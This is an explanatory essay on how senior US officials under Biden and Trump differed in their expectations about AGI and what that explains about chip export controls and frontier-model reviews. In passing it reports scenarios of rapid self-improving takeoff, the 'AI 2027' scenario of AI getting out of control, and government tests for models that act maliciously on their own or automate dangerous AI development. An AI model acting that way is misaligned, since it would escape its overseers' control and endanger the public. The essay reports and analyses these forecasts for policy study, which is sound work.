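# How senior US officials' expectations about AGI changed from Biden to Trump, and what the change explains

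## The terms, offices and policies involved

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do almost any cognitive task at least as well as a person. The advisers who shaped AI policy for Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump disagreed about how near it was. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein (2025), in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, that he expected extraordinarily capable systems within a couple of years, "quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency". That was in March 2025, six weeks after Buchanan had left the White House. In August David Sacks, Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", in a post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted in full. ("Doomer" is a dismissive word for people who warn of catastrophe from AI.)

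Policy changed over the same months. Biden's government had restricted exports of AI chips and founded an institute to test AI models for dangers. Trump's government dropped the broadest of the export rules, renamed the institute and changed its mission, and promoted AI adoption at home and sales abroad. Officials who did not expect AGI may have seen no reason to keep policies built for it. That explanation needs testing, because the older policies also had other motives and Trump's government brought back reviews of new models in 2026. Testing it requires care about words, offices and dates.

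### What officials mean by AGI

Officials use the term loosely. Buchanan gave Klein roughly the definition above but complained that he did not love the term. People outside government use it even more loosely. The political scientist Jon Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, found definitions ranging from human-level intelligence, through economically useful kinds of thinking only, to a new "transhuman" form of life. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that his company knew how to build AGI. By August he was calling the term not useful, as Goldman (2025) reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*. In the defence act of December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to form a committee to plan for, among other things, systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The relevant text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA,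 Section 1535* (2025), defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI.

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the economy, security and society on a large scale, whether or not it counts as AGI. A system that wrote most of the world's software and found most of the security holes in it would qualify even if it did half of an office manager's tasks very badly. Buchanan discussed the two together when he spoke of the economic, military and intelligence advantages of "AGI or transformative AI", and much of what he then described, such as faster analysis of satellite images, requires only transformative AI or something less powerful.

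Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all cognitive tasks. In September 2026, Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the new name covers whatever US law already defines as AI. An official who praises "super intelligence" after that date may therefore mean ordinary AI, such as a spam filter, rather than superintelligence. However, the order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

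Rapid takeoff is the idea that an AI able to improve itself would pull far ahead of all rivals in a short time. One company's model would become good enough at AI research to design a better model, which would design the next one faster, until competitors who had been a few months behind could no longer catch up. Expecting a rapid takeoff is different from expecting AGI soon. Someone could expect AGI in two years with several companies remaining close competitors throughout, or AGI in thirty years followed by a takeoff lasting weeks.

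A timeline belief is a person's view of how likely AGI or transformative AI is to arrive by a given date. Suppose one official puts the chance of AGI within four years at 2 percent and another at 30 percent. Both can truthfully call it unlikely, but the second still has a strong reason to start preparing, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down.

Two officials can both say that AGI is not coming soon and still disagree about nearly everything else. When Klein asked him about the strict definition, Buchanan said he did not know that "we'll quite see that in the next four years or so". He doubted only that AI would cover almost every task by then, and he expected something close to it. Sacks was arguing against a fast takeoff, and his post gives no date for AGI. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not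 win the AI future. In the same speech, which Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quoted, he warned that too much regulation might "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Vance was playing down the danger of AI, which does not imply any particular date for AGI.

### Who decides

The president signs executive orders and can overrule everyone else in the executive branch. Nearly all the policies covered here rest on executive orders or agency rules rather than new statutes, so the opinions of a few people could matter a great deal. A new president could also undo these policies quickly, and Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office.

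The National Security Council brings together the president's senior security officials, and its White House staff coordinate policy among the departments. The staff can draft a presidential memorandum or push a reluctant department to decide, but they cannot issue a rule that binds a chip company. Buchanan worked largely on this kind of coordination. That work led to a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024, which he told Klein had come too late for his team to build on much.

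The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises on research and technology. Michael Kratsios, who also served in Trump's first administration, has directed it since March 2025. The office led the writing of the AI Action Plan, Trump's main statement of AI strategy, according to a House Science Committee hearing charter (2026).

As "czar", Sacks held a newer kind of post. The word is a nickname for a White House adviser who works across departments on one subject, and whose influence depends heavily on access to the president. Sacks also had one formal assignment. A January 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025) made him, as special adviser, jointly responsible for the Action Plan with the science adviser and the national security adviser, and gave them 180 days. In March 2026 Trump made him co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, which Fox Business'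 *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* presented as a wider role. Platformer noted that he had left the czar's post by May.

Export controls are rules requiring a government licence to send listed goods or technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the controls on AI chips, and consults other departments on licences. Commerce also houses the AI testing body that began as the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo under Biden and Howard Lutnick under Trump, therefore oversees both the chip rules and the testing of models.

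The offices responsible for AI policy changed in 2026. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the lead on reviewing frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough in cyber operations to fall under the order, and Commerce has only a consulting role. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include Vance, the defence and Treasury secretaries and, once again, Sacks (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI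 task force*, 2026), and it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

Congress has a mostly peripheral role. It created a Pentagon committee that must examine possible paths to AGI and report by 31 January 2027, but the committee has no vote on chip exports to China.

### The policies in order

The table uses two Nvidia chips as markers for the argument over sales to China, the H20 and the much more powerful H200.

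| Date | Policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Commerce restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | Commerce tightens the chip controls |
| October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110, under which developers of the most powerful models must share safety test results with the government |
| November 2023 | The administration announces AISI |
| December 2024 | Commerce extends the controls to more chipmaking equipment and to advanced memory chips |
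| January 2025 | Commerce issues the diffusion rule, with worldwide limits on exports of advanced AI chips |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| April 2025 | The administration requires licences for H20 sales to China |
| May 2025 | Commerce withdraws the diffusion rule |
| June 2025 | AISI becomes CAISI |
| July 2025 | The administration agrees to license H20 sales to China; the White House publishes the AI Action Plan |
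| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow H200 sales to approved customers in China |
| May 2026 | Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to give CAISI early access to new models |
| June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary pre-release review of frontier models |

### What counts as evidence of a belief

Official documents are good evidence of policy because they have exact dates and, often, legal force, but they are much poorer evidence of what anyone believed. Several offices usually contribute to the wording, and the person who signs may have written none of it. The June 2026 order refers to "new national security considerations" and never mentions AGI. Its drafters could have written the same text whether they expected AGI in 2027 or never. Fact sheets are also promotional. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on that order credits Trump with eliminating Biden's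 "overreaching and harmful AI policies".

Speeches, posts and interviews by serving officials are closer to a person's own voice, and they show what that person said on a particular day. But serving officials are usually trying to persuade somebody, and much of what they say about AGI is also about the people who worry about it. Sacks's talk of a "doomer industrial complex", which Platformer quoted, concerns his opponents' motives and contains no forecast. Even his more careful August post mixes a claim about how models were developing with praise for American competition.

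Former officials can speak more freely, but they also have a record to defend. Klein remarked that many people from the Biden administration had called him to talk about the great work they had done. Hindsight is probably a bigger problem. Klein said his contacts in AI companies and government had once thought AGI might take five, ten or fifteen years, and had since shortened that to two or three. If Biden's officials also shortened their forecasts, what one of them expected in March 2025 is weak evidence of what they expected in October 2022. Remarks from the time, where they exist, deserve more weight than memories.

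Some of the reporting on 2026 relies on anonymous officials. They may be candid, but readers cannot check whether they took part in the decisions they describe.

### Four questions about cause

An official may have sincerely held a well-documented belief about AGI without it affecting policy. A belief can explain a decision only if it came first. The first chip controls preceded the release of ChatGPT by nearly two months, so the AGI talk that ChatGPT set off cannot explain them, although earlier conversations might. Sacks's best-known remark, his August 2025 post, came three months after Commerce withdrew the diffusion rule, so his earlier remarks matter more for that decision. Policy preferences can also influence beliefs, since an official who wants to sell chips for commercial reasons has a motive to conclude that AGI is far off.

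It matters whether the person who held a belief had a say in the policy. Buchanan and Sacks both had a say in overall strategy, but not necessarily in every item in the table. A licence for a particular chip goes through Commerce and sometimes to the president, so the beliefs of Raimondo, Lutnick and Trump may matter more for that decision. An adviser's public argument may only defend what someone else had decided.

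The hardest of the four questions is whether other known causes would have produced the same policy anyway, because answering it means guessing about a history that did not happen. Military rivalry with China gave Biden's officials a reason to restrict chips even if AGI never arrived. Nvidia's lost sales, trade bargaining with Beijing and a general dislike of regulation gave Trump's officials reasons to loosen the rules whatever they thought about AGI. Where such causes were enough, the belief about AGI was at most an extra argument, though it might still have affected how far or how fast a policy went. The same belief can also support different policies. Someone who expects AGI in two years might want to keep chips from China, or to clear away domestic rules so that American companies get there first.

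The last question is whether the policy changed when the belief did. This is the most informative question when little else changed at the same time. The return of model reviews in 2026 comes close to such a case because the president stayed the same, but Sacks had given up the czar's post, and Anthropic had built Mythos, a model whose skill at breaking into computer systems alarmed the government. Officials who changed their minds about Mythos had learned something about hacking, which they could have done without revising their view of when AGI would arrive.

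## What Biden's AI and security officials expected

Ben Buchanan formed his views on AI before he joined the government, so they at least came before the policies they might explain. In the summer of 2020, while a professor at Georgetown University, he published "The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong" in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that computing power deserved more attention than data. Commentators at the time often called data the new oil, a comparison that seemed to favour China because it had so many internet users. Buchanan explained how he had come to focus on computing power in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025 for ChinaTalk, a podcast about China and technology.

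Two developments in 2020 had persuaded Buchanan. A team at OpenAI that included Dario Amodei, later a founder of Anthropic, published a paper on scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how models improve as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The team found that a language model's error in predicting text fell roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the computing power used in training. Each tenfold increase in computing power cut the error by about 11 percent. This improvement was modest, but it held across many tenfold increases, so a company could estimate how good a larger model would be before paying for it. In May, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a much larger language model than its predecessors, and Buchanan took it as further evidence that big investments would keep producing more capable machines.

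Buchanan recalled that in 2021 he expected AI to affect hacking, shape competition with China and keep improving with more computing power, though he said he "couldn't prove" these hypotheses to anyone. Those beliefs fell short of a forecast of AGI by a particular year. The scaling laws describe errors in predicting text, and nobody had a formula linking lower error to the ability to run a laboratory or plan a cyberattack. A forecast of AGI also requires companies to keep paying for bigger models, and lower error to keep producing broader skills.

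### Buchanan's forecast

In March 2025, Buchanan gave Klein a forecast that ran to the end of Trump's term, in January 2029. *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, an article about the interview in the newsletter Understanding AI, paraphrased his view as transformative AI probably arriving before the end of the decade. That deadline is slightly later, but "transformative AI" is probably a better label than AGI for what he had in mind, given his doubts about AGI in the strict sense.

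Three months before the Klein interview, while still in office, Buchanan avoided discussing AGI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *International AI Policy* (2024). His host, Gregory Allen, praised the administration for grappling openly with AGI's possible consequences. Buchanan replied by describing general-purpose systems that can do more than one task, "without getting into the AGI discussion". He said such systems had tremendous value for national security "even if they're not general intelligence". This may explain some of his dislike of the term. An intelligence agency has to decide whether to use the models available this year, and debating whether they count as AGI does not help it decide.

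The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of predictions that AGI is near, argued in *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI* that Klein had been overconfident in the interview, presenting AGI as more or less imminent. Marcus agreed that AGI would matter a great deal when it came. His criticism applies less well to Buchanan, who had said only "quite likely".

Klein complained that the policies Buchanan was describing looked small if Buchanan was right about how much was coming and how soon. Buchanan replied that a person can see the trend without having a full plan for it. He has a point, because an official can be confident that models will get much better without knowing which jobs will go first or which law would help. A bad rule written early may also be hard to remove. But not knowing the right response is a reason to prepare several, and Biden's team had four years. Buchanan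 did tell ChinaTalk that the government had hired probably more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to help it deal with AI. That was real preparation, although it would also have been sensible if AI had stayed at its 2024 level.

Klein's objection is also useful because people's actions are often better evidence of their beliefs than their words. Small policies could mean that Biden's officials did not believe the forecast, that they believed it but had no good ideas, or that they had ideas but not the votes in Congress. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, similarly concluded after interviewing Biden's national security adviser that the usual tools of policy and diplomacy had little to offer against the most extreme possibilities.

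Buchanan was no less confident by late 2025. He saw no sign that progress was slowing and thought it might be accelerating. His main example was AlphaEvolve, a Google system that had found a faster way to multiply matrices, a core operation in training AI. He called this the best evidence yet of AI helping to build better AI. The practical gain was small, since Google reported that one piece of software ran 23 percent faster and its Gemini models took 1 percent less time to train. Buchanan also disclosed that he was advising Anthropic and other AI companies, which have an interest in people believing that AI will soon be very powerful. He still said that one of the most important questions for researchers was how good AI would get and when, and that he would never advise a country to bet its whole future on superintelligence.

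### Sullivan's planning assumption

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser (APNSA), took the possibility of fast AI progress seriously but did not predict it. In a speech to officers and officials at the National Defense University on 24 October 2024, he recalled asking scientists, company heads and civil society groups what would happen next (Sullivan, 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*). At one extreme, people told him that AI would keep growing exponentially and building on itself, perhaps "well within this decade". At the other, people said that progress had levelled off or soon would, and that most of the work lay in applying what already existed.

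Sullivan did not say which group he found more convincing. He said his job was to prepare the government for every scenario between the two, whether in 2025, 2027, 2030 or later. But some of his advice leans towards fast growth. He wanted the country to add tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power within a few years (a gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor). Building on that scale makes much more sense if AI keeps needing bigger data centres.

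He gave nearly the same answer ten months later, when he was a professor at Harvard. Labenz asked him how "AGI pilled" he was, meaning how convinced he was that AGI is near. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, Sullivan called transformative AI in the next couple of years a "distinct possibility" that the government had to base its plans on. He did not think it inevitable by 2027, 2028 or "even 2030". His reason was again that very smart people disagreed. The interview matches his speech in office, so hindsight is much less of a concern with Sullivan than with most former officials.

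"Distinct possibility" could mean a 10 percent chance or a 40 percent one. Sullivan also treated "AGI or powerful AI or even ASI" (artificial superintelligence) as much the same event.

Sullivan was less comfortable with the more dramatic scenarios. He told Labenz that he thinks in linear and concrete terms and struggled with ideas such as recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly improving itself) leading to "a nation of geniuses in a data center". He sorted AI's effects into security, economics, society and existential questions. He put most of his effort into the first three, and found the existential questions too imponderable for now. When Labenz pushed back, Sullivan said he did take existential risk seriously but had better answers on hacking and lost jobs.

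He was still worried about AI. In January 2025, at one of the administration's last press briefings, a reporter asked him to name the greatest threat facing the incoming government. He said China and Russia would be easy answers but chose the "breathtaking speed" with which AI would transform the world, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US*.

### Eight possible worlds

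Sullivan later formalized this way of planning. In January 2026, he and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems in the government, published an article in *Foreign Affairs* (also available from Kritik Bakis as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They argued that confident AI policies usually rest on unstated guesses about three things.

The article's first question is whether AI will reach superintelligence, defined as including the ability to improve itself, or stay for a long period at "bounded and jagged" intelligence. Bounded means that progress eventually hits limits, at least for a while. Jagged means a system may be superb at mathematics or coding and poor at judgement or physical work. The second question is whether rivals can copy a breakthrough quickly, for instance by stealing a model's weights (its parameters) or training a weaker model to imitate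 a stronger one. The third is whether China is racing to build the most advanced models or concentrating on using and spreading existing ones. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

| World | AI progress | Copying a breakthrough | China | Main American task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Get to the frontier first and secure it |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Manage a lead and share access selectively with allies |
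| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Strengthen defences while staying at the frontier |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Decide how to use a short-lived lead |
| 5 | Bounded and jagged | Hard | Racing | Fund long-term research and get AI into wide use |
| 6 | Bounded and jagged | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead for safety and shared prosperity |
| 7 | Bounded and jagged | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad before Chinese ones |
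| 8 | Bounded and jagged | Easy | Not racing | Compete on deployment, as with 5G phone networks |

World 1 is closest to what people worried about near-term AGI usually imagine. In it, superintelligence is within reach and hard to copy, so whoever builds it first may gain a lasting economic and military advantage. Sullivan and Feldman think the United States might then need a second Manhattan Project, with public money, heavy secrecy and wider use of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The government would have to choose between concentrating the work in one organisation, which is easier to guard, and having several laboratories compete, which might get results sooner. It would also tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them and protect model weights and data centres against theft and sabotage.

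The same speed would make accidents more likely. The article therefore suggests that the United States and China might agree to limit development while their safety work caught up, although neither would trust the other and each would gain by cheating. If the United States built AGI first, it would have to decide whether to stop other countries from building it too.

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much of this depends on AGI or something beyond it. If progress is bounded but copying stays hard and China keeps racing, the emergency spending is no longer justified, but the export controls remain useful. If copying is also easy, the controls lose much of their value and in extreme cases could harm the United States in the competition to spread its systems abroad. Even in a world with superintelligence, the controls can become useless if copying is easy because China has developed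 good chips of its own. Two officials who expect AGI at the same time could therefore disagree about chip exports because they disagree about what China's engineers can build.

Sullivan and Feldman want the government to pick the world it thinks most likely, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the most dangerous of the others. They do not pick one or put probabilities on any of the eight. That leaves the hardest part undone, because a budget has to favour some worlds over others. The scheme also has no obvious place for a machine that meets the definition of AGI and then stops improving, since the dividing line is superintelligence. Sullivan's October 2024 speech already raised the question about the pace of progress, but the full scheme dates from 2026, so it does not show how his staff reasoned before the first chip controls in 2022.

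### The staff group

Sullivan's interest in AI owed a good deal to a few of his staff. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a small group with "convictions about the importance of computing power" arrived at the White House in 2021. He named himself, Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins. Chhabra coordinated technology and national security at the National Security Council. Buchanan directed technology and national security there before becoming special adviser in the chief of staff's office. He credited Chhabra and Khan with much of the work on the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories in the United States, but he did not regard the law as an AGI policy.

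The group's White House colleagues did not already share its views. Most of the White House in 2021 was busy with Covid and Afghanistan, and Buchanan recalled a colleague telling him in a meeting that "Professor Buchanan" had worked out the theory but that everyone else was dealing with practice. But Sullivan, Buchanan said, "gave us a lot of rope".

There is much less evidence about when the others expected AGI. At CSIS in December 2024, Allen asked Buchanan whether officials had increasingly general models in mind when they wrote the 2022 chip controls. Buchanan said he had long been sure that frontier AI mattered for national security, but he would not speak for his colleagues because he "did not have this conversation" with them. His later remark about shared convictions was about computing power, not when AGI would arrive.

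Chhabra has said more than Khan, McGuire or Collins, but he said it after leaving government. By September 2025 he was head of national security policy at Anthropic, and in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* he described the company's view that "transformative capabilities" would arrive over the next three years. He told listeners to apply a healthy discount to that view. He said that if they still thought it more likely than not, or 60 or 70 percent likely, the consequences for grand strategy would be significant and the United States should be preparing. The percentages were illustrations, not quite a personal forecast, and he was speaking for a company that sells AI.

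Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, asked Chhabra how much a small chance of futures that sound like science fiction had influenced policymaking. Chhabra answered with what Anthropic's coding model could already do and how cheaply AI could repeat a famous data breach. Later in the interview, he recalled that the development of language models, and where it was heading, had been a big focus in 2022. That suggests the group was looking ahead to much better models, but it is little evidence of how much better they expected models to get, or how soon. Collins and Buchanan later wrote a *Foreign Affairs* essay that also recommended policy, calling for a new bargain between the government and the technology industry.

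### The October 2024 memorandum

The administration's most considered official statement about the pace of progress is the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024), which Biden signed on the day of Sullivan's speech. A senior official told reporters beforehand that the memorandum was based on the administration's belief that frontier AI was "poised to shape geopolitical, military, and intelligence competition" (White House, *Background Press Call*, 2024).

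Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI says that technological change cannot be predicted with certainty, but that the forces behind recent AI progress "show little sign of abating". It lists better algorithms, more efficient hardware, growing investment by industry and larger sets of training data. It is more tentative about what these inputs will produce, saying only that AI of the current kind "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose". This is roughly what a cautious person would conclude from the scaling laws. The passage gives no dates and does not mention AGI.

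Some of the memorandum's later instructions are bolder. It gave AISI 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts by itself, or automate the development of other dangerous models. A rapid takeoff would begin with AI building AI, so the last of these suggests that officials took that possibility seriously enough to test for it.

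Much of the rest of the memorandum is routine administration. The drafters asked for recommendations on procurement rules within 210 days, new hiring policies, and annual reports from several departments for at least five years. Taken alone, the memorandum suggests that they expected AI to improve rapidly but had no particular date in mind for AGI.

### Officials with other priorities

Senior officials outside this circle had other concerns about AI. Raimondo, at Commerce, and Alan Estevez, who ran its export control bureau, were responsible for the chip rules. Estevez had spent much of his career on logistics and purchasing at the Pentagon and defended the controls on military grounds. Raimondo told the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was a fool's errand and that investment at home mattered more than export controls. Someone who expected AGI within two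 or three years would have had a strong reason to value even a short delay in China's progress.

Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, oversaw much of the work on Biden's 2023 executive order. Buchanan thanked him for giving the AI staff political protection. Reed told the Associated Press that year that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain and had found plenty more to worry about. That worry doesn't show that Biden had any idea when such an AI might arrive. The most specific statement about pace that Sullivan quoted from him was that the next ten years would bring more technological change than the last fifty.

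Arati Prabhakar took over the White House science office in October 2022, the month it published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The blueprint addresses problems people already faced, such as discrimination by algorithms and loss of privacy. At CSIS, Allen reported that an earlier panellist thought the national security memorandum read as if it came from a different administration than the blueprint and the executive order. Buchanan answered that the documents were consistent and that the same people had written them. But he then credited Alondra Nelson and her team at the science office with leading the blueprint, and he described the executive order as covering health care, hiring and housing, with some national security "but not a ton".

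None of these four officials is known for a forecast like Buchanan's, but that is weak evidence about what they privately thought. The evidence about the departments is a little better, because Buchanan and Sullivan both complained about them. Buchanan said people at the Pentagon would respond to talk of a revolution within AI by pointing out that they had funded AI research decades ago. He named three leaders in the intelligence agencies who "got this", which suggests that many others had not. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that the Pentagon had brilliant people who understood AI's promise and dangers, but that its culture and bureaucracy got in their way.

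### Whether the administration expected AGI

Critics and supporters both sometimes treat Buchanan's view as the government's. *The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, cites Klein's interview with Buchanan when it describes both the Biden and Trump administrations as helping American companies in a "race to AGI". The interview is weak evidence for the claim about the Biden administration. Its title refers to what "the government" knows, but Klein was talking to one former adviser who had spent years trying to persuade the rest of the government.

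The officials made their most confident statements in 2025, after leaving office. During the administration, Buchanan avoided the word AGI, Sullivan described a range of opinion, and the memorandum used the word "may". Buchanan probably became more direct both because he could speak more freely and because he grew more confident as the models improved.

Perhaps two or three people in the Biden administration therefore expected AGI within years, and only if the term includes systems that fall slightly short of it. Sullivan did not, and there is little sign that Raimondo, Estevez, Reed or Prabhakar did. But the few who did had disproportionate influence because they worked for Sullivan, who could act on their advice without sharing their confidence.

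## How Sacks and Krishnan argued against near-term AGI

In 2025, Trump's White House, like Biden's, took many of its ideas about AI from a few people. Unlike Buchanan, who had come to government from a university, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan came from venture capital. Both men argued in public that claims about AGI went far beyond what the technology could do.

### Two investors in the White House

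Sacks was an early executive at PayPal, then a founder and investor. He co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast about technology, business and politics. When he began advising the White House, his firm, Craft Ventures, moved to sell its stakes in Meta and in Elon Musk's company xAI, according to *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025).

Sacks had Trump's attention from the start. Three days into the new term, with Sacks beside him, Trump signed the order that commissioned the AI Action Plan and asked whether it would take the country to the forefront. "Absolutely," Sacks replied. "We got to win." Leo Schwartz of The Information, who described the exchange, wrote that staff turnover, turf battles and clashing views later upended the administration's plans.

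Krishnan had managed products at Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter. In 2021 he became a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, where he opened the London office and focused on AI and cryptocurrency, according to the Milken Institute's biography, *Sriram Krishnan*. Trump chose him in 2024 as senior White House policy adviser for AI. The appointment caused a row on the right over his support for skilled immigration, not AI, according to Brady (2026) in *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration*.

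Sacks had more formal authority than Krishnan, because the January order made him jointly responsible for the Action Plan and gave Krishnan's post no such role. Sacks also pressed publicly for looser controls on chip exports. But neither man's job guaranteed him a say in Trump's decisions. In August 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell some AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the sales. According to Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, White House technology staff reportedly never vetted the deal, and some officials were considering resigning over it.

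### Sacks's argument about takeoff

Sacks published his best-known statement about AGI on 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5. In it, he argued against the prediction of a rapid takeoff ending in a "godlike superintelligence".

Sacks's main evidence against a rapid take-off was that the leading models were getting similar scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), and companies kept overtaking each other with new releases. If one company's model had begun to improve itself rapidly, its scores should have pulled ahead and stayed there. Sacks wrote that leapfrogging "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off".

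Sacks was right that nobody had achieved a takeoff by August 2025, but hardly anyone had predicted one by then. People who worry about a rapid takeoff mostly expect it to begin once AI can do most of the work of AI research, and until then they too would expect several companies to stay close together. So the close race Sacks described was roughly what both sides should have expected, which makes it poor evidence for choosing between them.

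A small lead could also become a large one. Suppose two companies are three months apart, and the leader builds a model that makes its research ten times faster. By the time the second company has an equally good model, the leader has done work that would once have taken thirty months. If the model makes research only one and a half times faster, the leader has done four and a half months' work, and the two companies are still close. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much AI can speed up its own development and how easily competitors can copy the results. Benchmark scores from 2025 don't settle either question, although the constant leapfrogging suggests that good ideas were spreading quickly between companies.

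Sacks also observed that models were specialising in personality, coding or mathematics, whereas the doomers had supposedly expected one model to become all-knowing. This is weaker evidence, since a company may concentrate on coding because programmers pay well for it. Coding is also the skill most useful for automating AI research.

Sacks's last observation was that AI still depended on people. They had to give models context and extensive prompts, verify the output, and repeat the process before a business got much value from it. He said models were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives. He borrowed a phrase from the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who says that AI works "middle-to-middle" rather than end-to-end, meaning that a person has to start the job and finish it. Sacks concluded that predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

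That was a fair description of most office use of AI in 2025, and it is the part of his post that bears most directly on whether AGI was near. It bears less on takeoff, because a model doesn't need to choose its own goals to start one. Its developers could tell it to build a better model. It was also early to make the claim about jobs. Lichtenberg pointed to a survey showing a 140 percent jump in layoffs that July, with nearly half of them connected to AI and other technological changes, though one month of layoffs is weak evidence.

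In the rest of the post, Sacks explained why he liked the situation, which he called "Goldilocks". He said five large American companies were competing hard, though he did not name them and Lichtenberg could not tell which five he meant. He also said that open models, which anyone can download and modify, offered 80 to 90 percent of the capability at 10 to 20 percent of the cost, and that startups could build specialised products on top of the big models. His own fear about AI was that a dominant company and the government would use it together for censorship, and he thought several strong competitors made this harder.

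Sacks did believe that a lead in AI could last. He told the radio host Hugh Hewitt that it is hard to catch up after falling behind, because the leader may establish "moats", including research breakthroughs, and because developers stick with whichever platform has the most users. He was talking about competition between the United States and China, and his main example was app stores. This is also a winner-takes-most view, but the lead comes from customers and software developers instead of a self-improving machine. This view also made selling American technology abroad look urgent.

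Sacks hedged the August post twice. He wrote that "the AI race is highly dynamic so this could change," and that the market might shrink to a few companies after the investment boom. Many people who quoted the post left these caveats out. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the whole post on Marginal Revolution under a heading that declared Sacks correct. Cowen said he was quite pleased with GPT-5 but thought it was evidence against the more extreme scenarios, both destructive and utopian.

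### GPT-5 and "imminent AGI"

Sacks's timing helped him because GPT-5 had disappointed people. More than two years had passed since GPT-4, and many users expected a leap like GPT-4's. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, published the day after the launch, reported that GPT-5 performed about as well as OpenAI's existing models on several coding benchmarks and did significantly worse than xAI's Grok 4 on a test of puzzles that people find easy. Gary Marcus said the industry had reached diminishing returns. The launch also went badly. The software that decides which version of the model should answer a question broke, usage limits annoyed customers, and many of them missed the old model's personality. Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things".

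Within about a month of the launch, Krishnan wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He gave no argument in the post but promised to write about it separately. He did not define AGI or say what he meant by imminent.

He returned to the subject later in 2025, when Daniel Kokotajlo pushed back his forecast for AGI. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had led the writing of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI reaches AGI in 2027 and soon afterwards gets out of control. Marcus reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Krishnan was angry at having been sold a false story. Marcus, who was also angry, wrote that the United States had built its entire national policy around the belief that AGI was near.

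That is hard to reconcile with the Trump government's actions. By then it had withdrawn the diffusion rule, and two of its main AI advisers had publicly argued against the belief in near-term AGI. Marcus had a better point about the scenario's influence on public debate, though the Kokotajlo team had been more careful than many of its readers. It gave 2027 as its "most likely" year for fully autonomous coding, and some of its members expected that to take longer, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Moving a forecast back by several years is an embarrassing correction after so much publicity, but it does not show that AGI is far away.

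### Which claims each man made

Sacks and Krishnan's statements contain at least three separate claims, though people tend to quote them as a single position. Evidence for one claim is often irrelevant to another.

Krishnan said directly that AGI was not near. Sacks came close to saying this when he called AGI overhyped, but an overhyped technology could still arrive in five years.

Sacks argued mainly against a rapid takeoff, in which AI progress would be sudden and one company would win everything. He could be right even if AGI arrived in 2027. Krishnan objected instead to policy and business decisions that assumed AGI was about to arrive.

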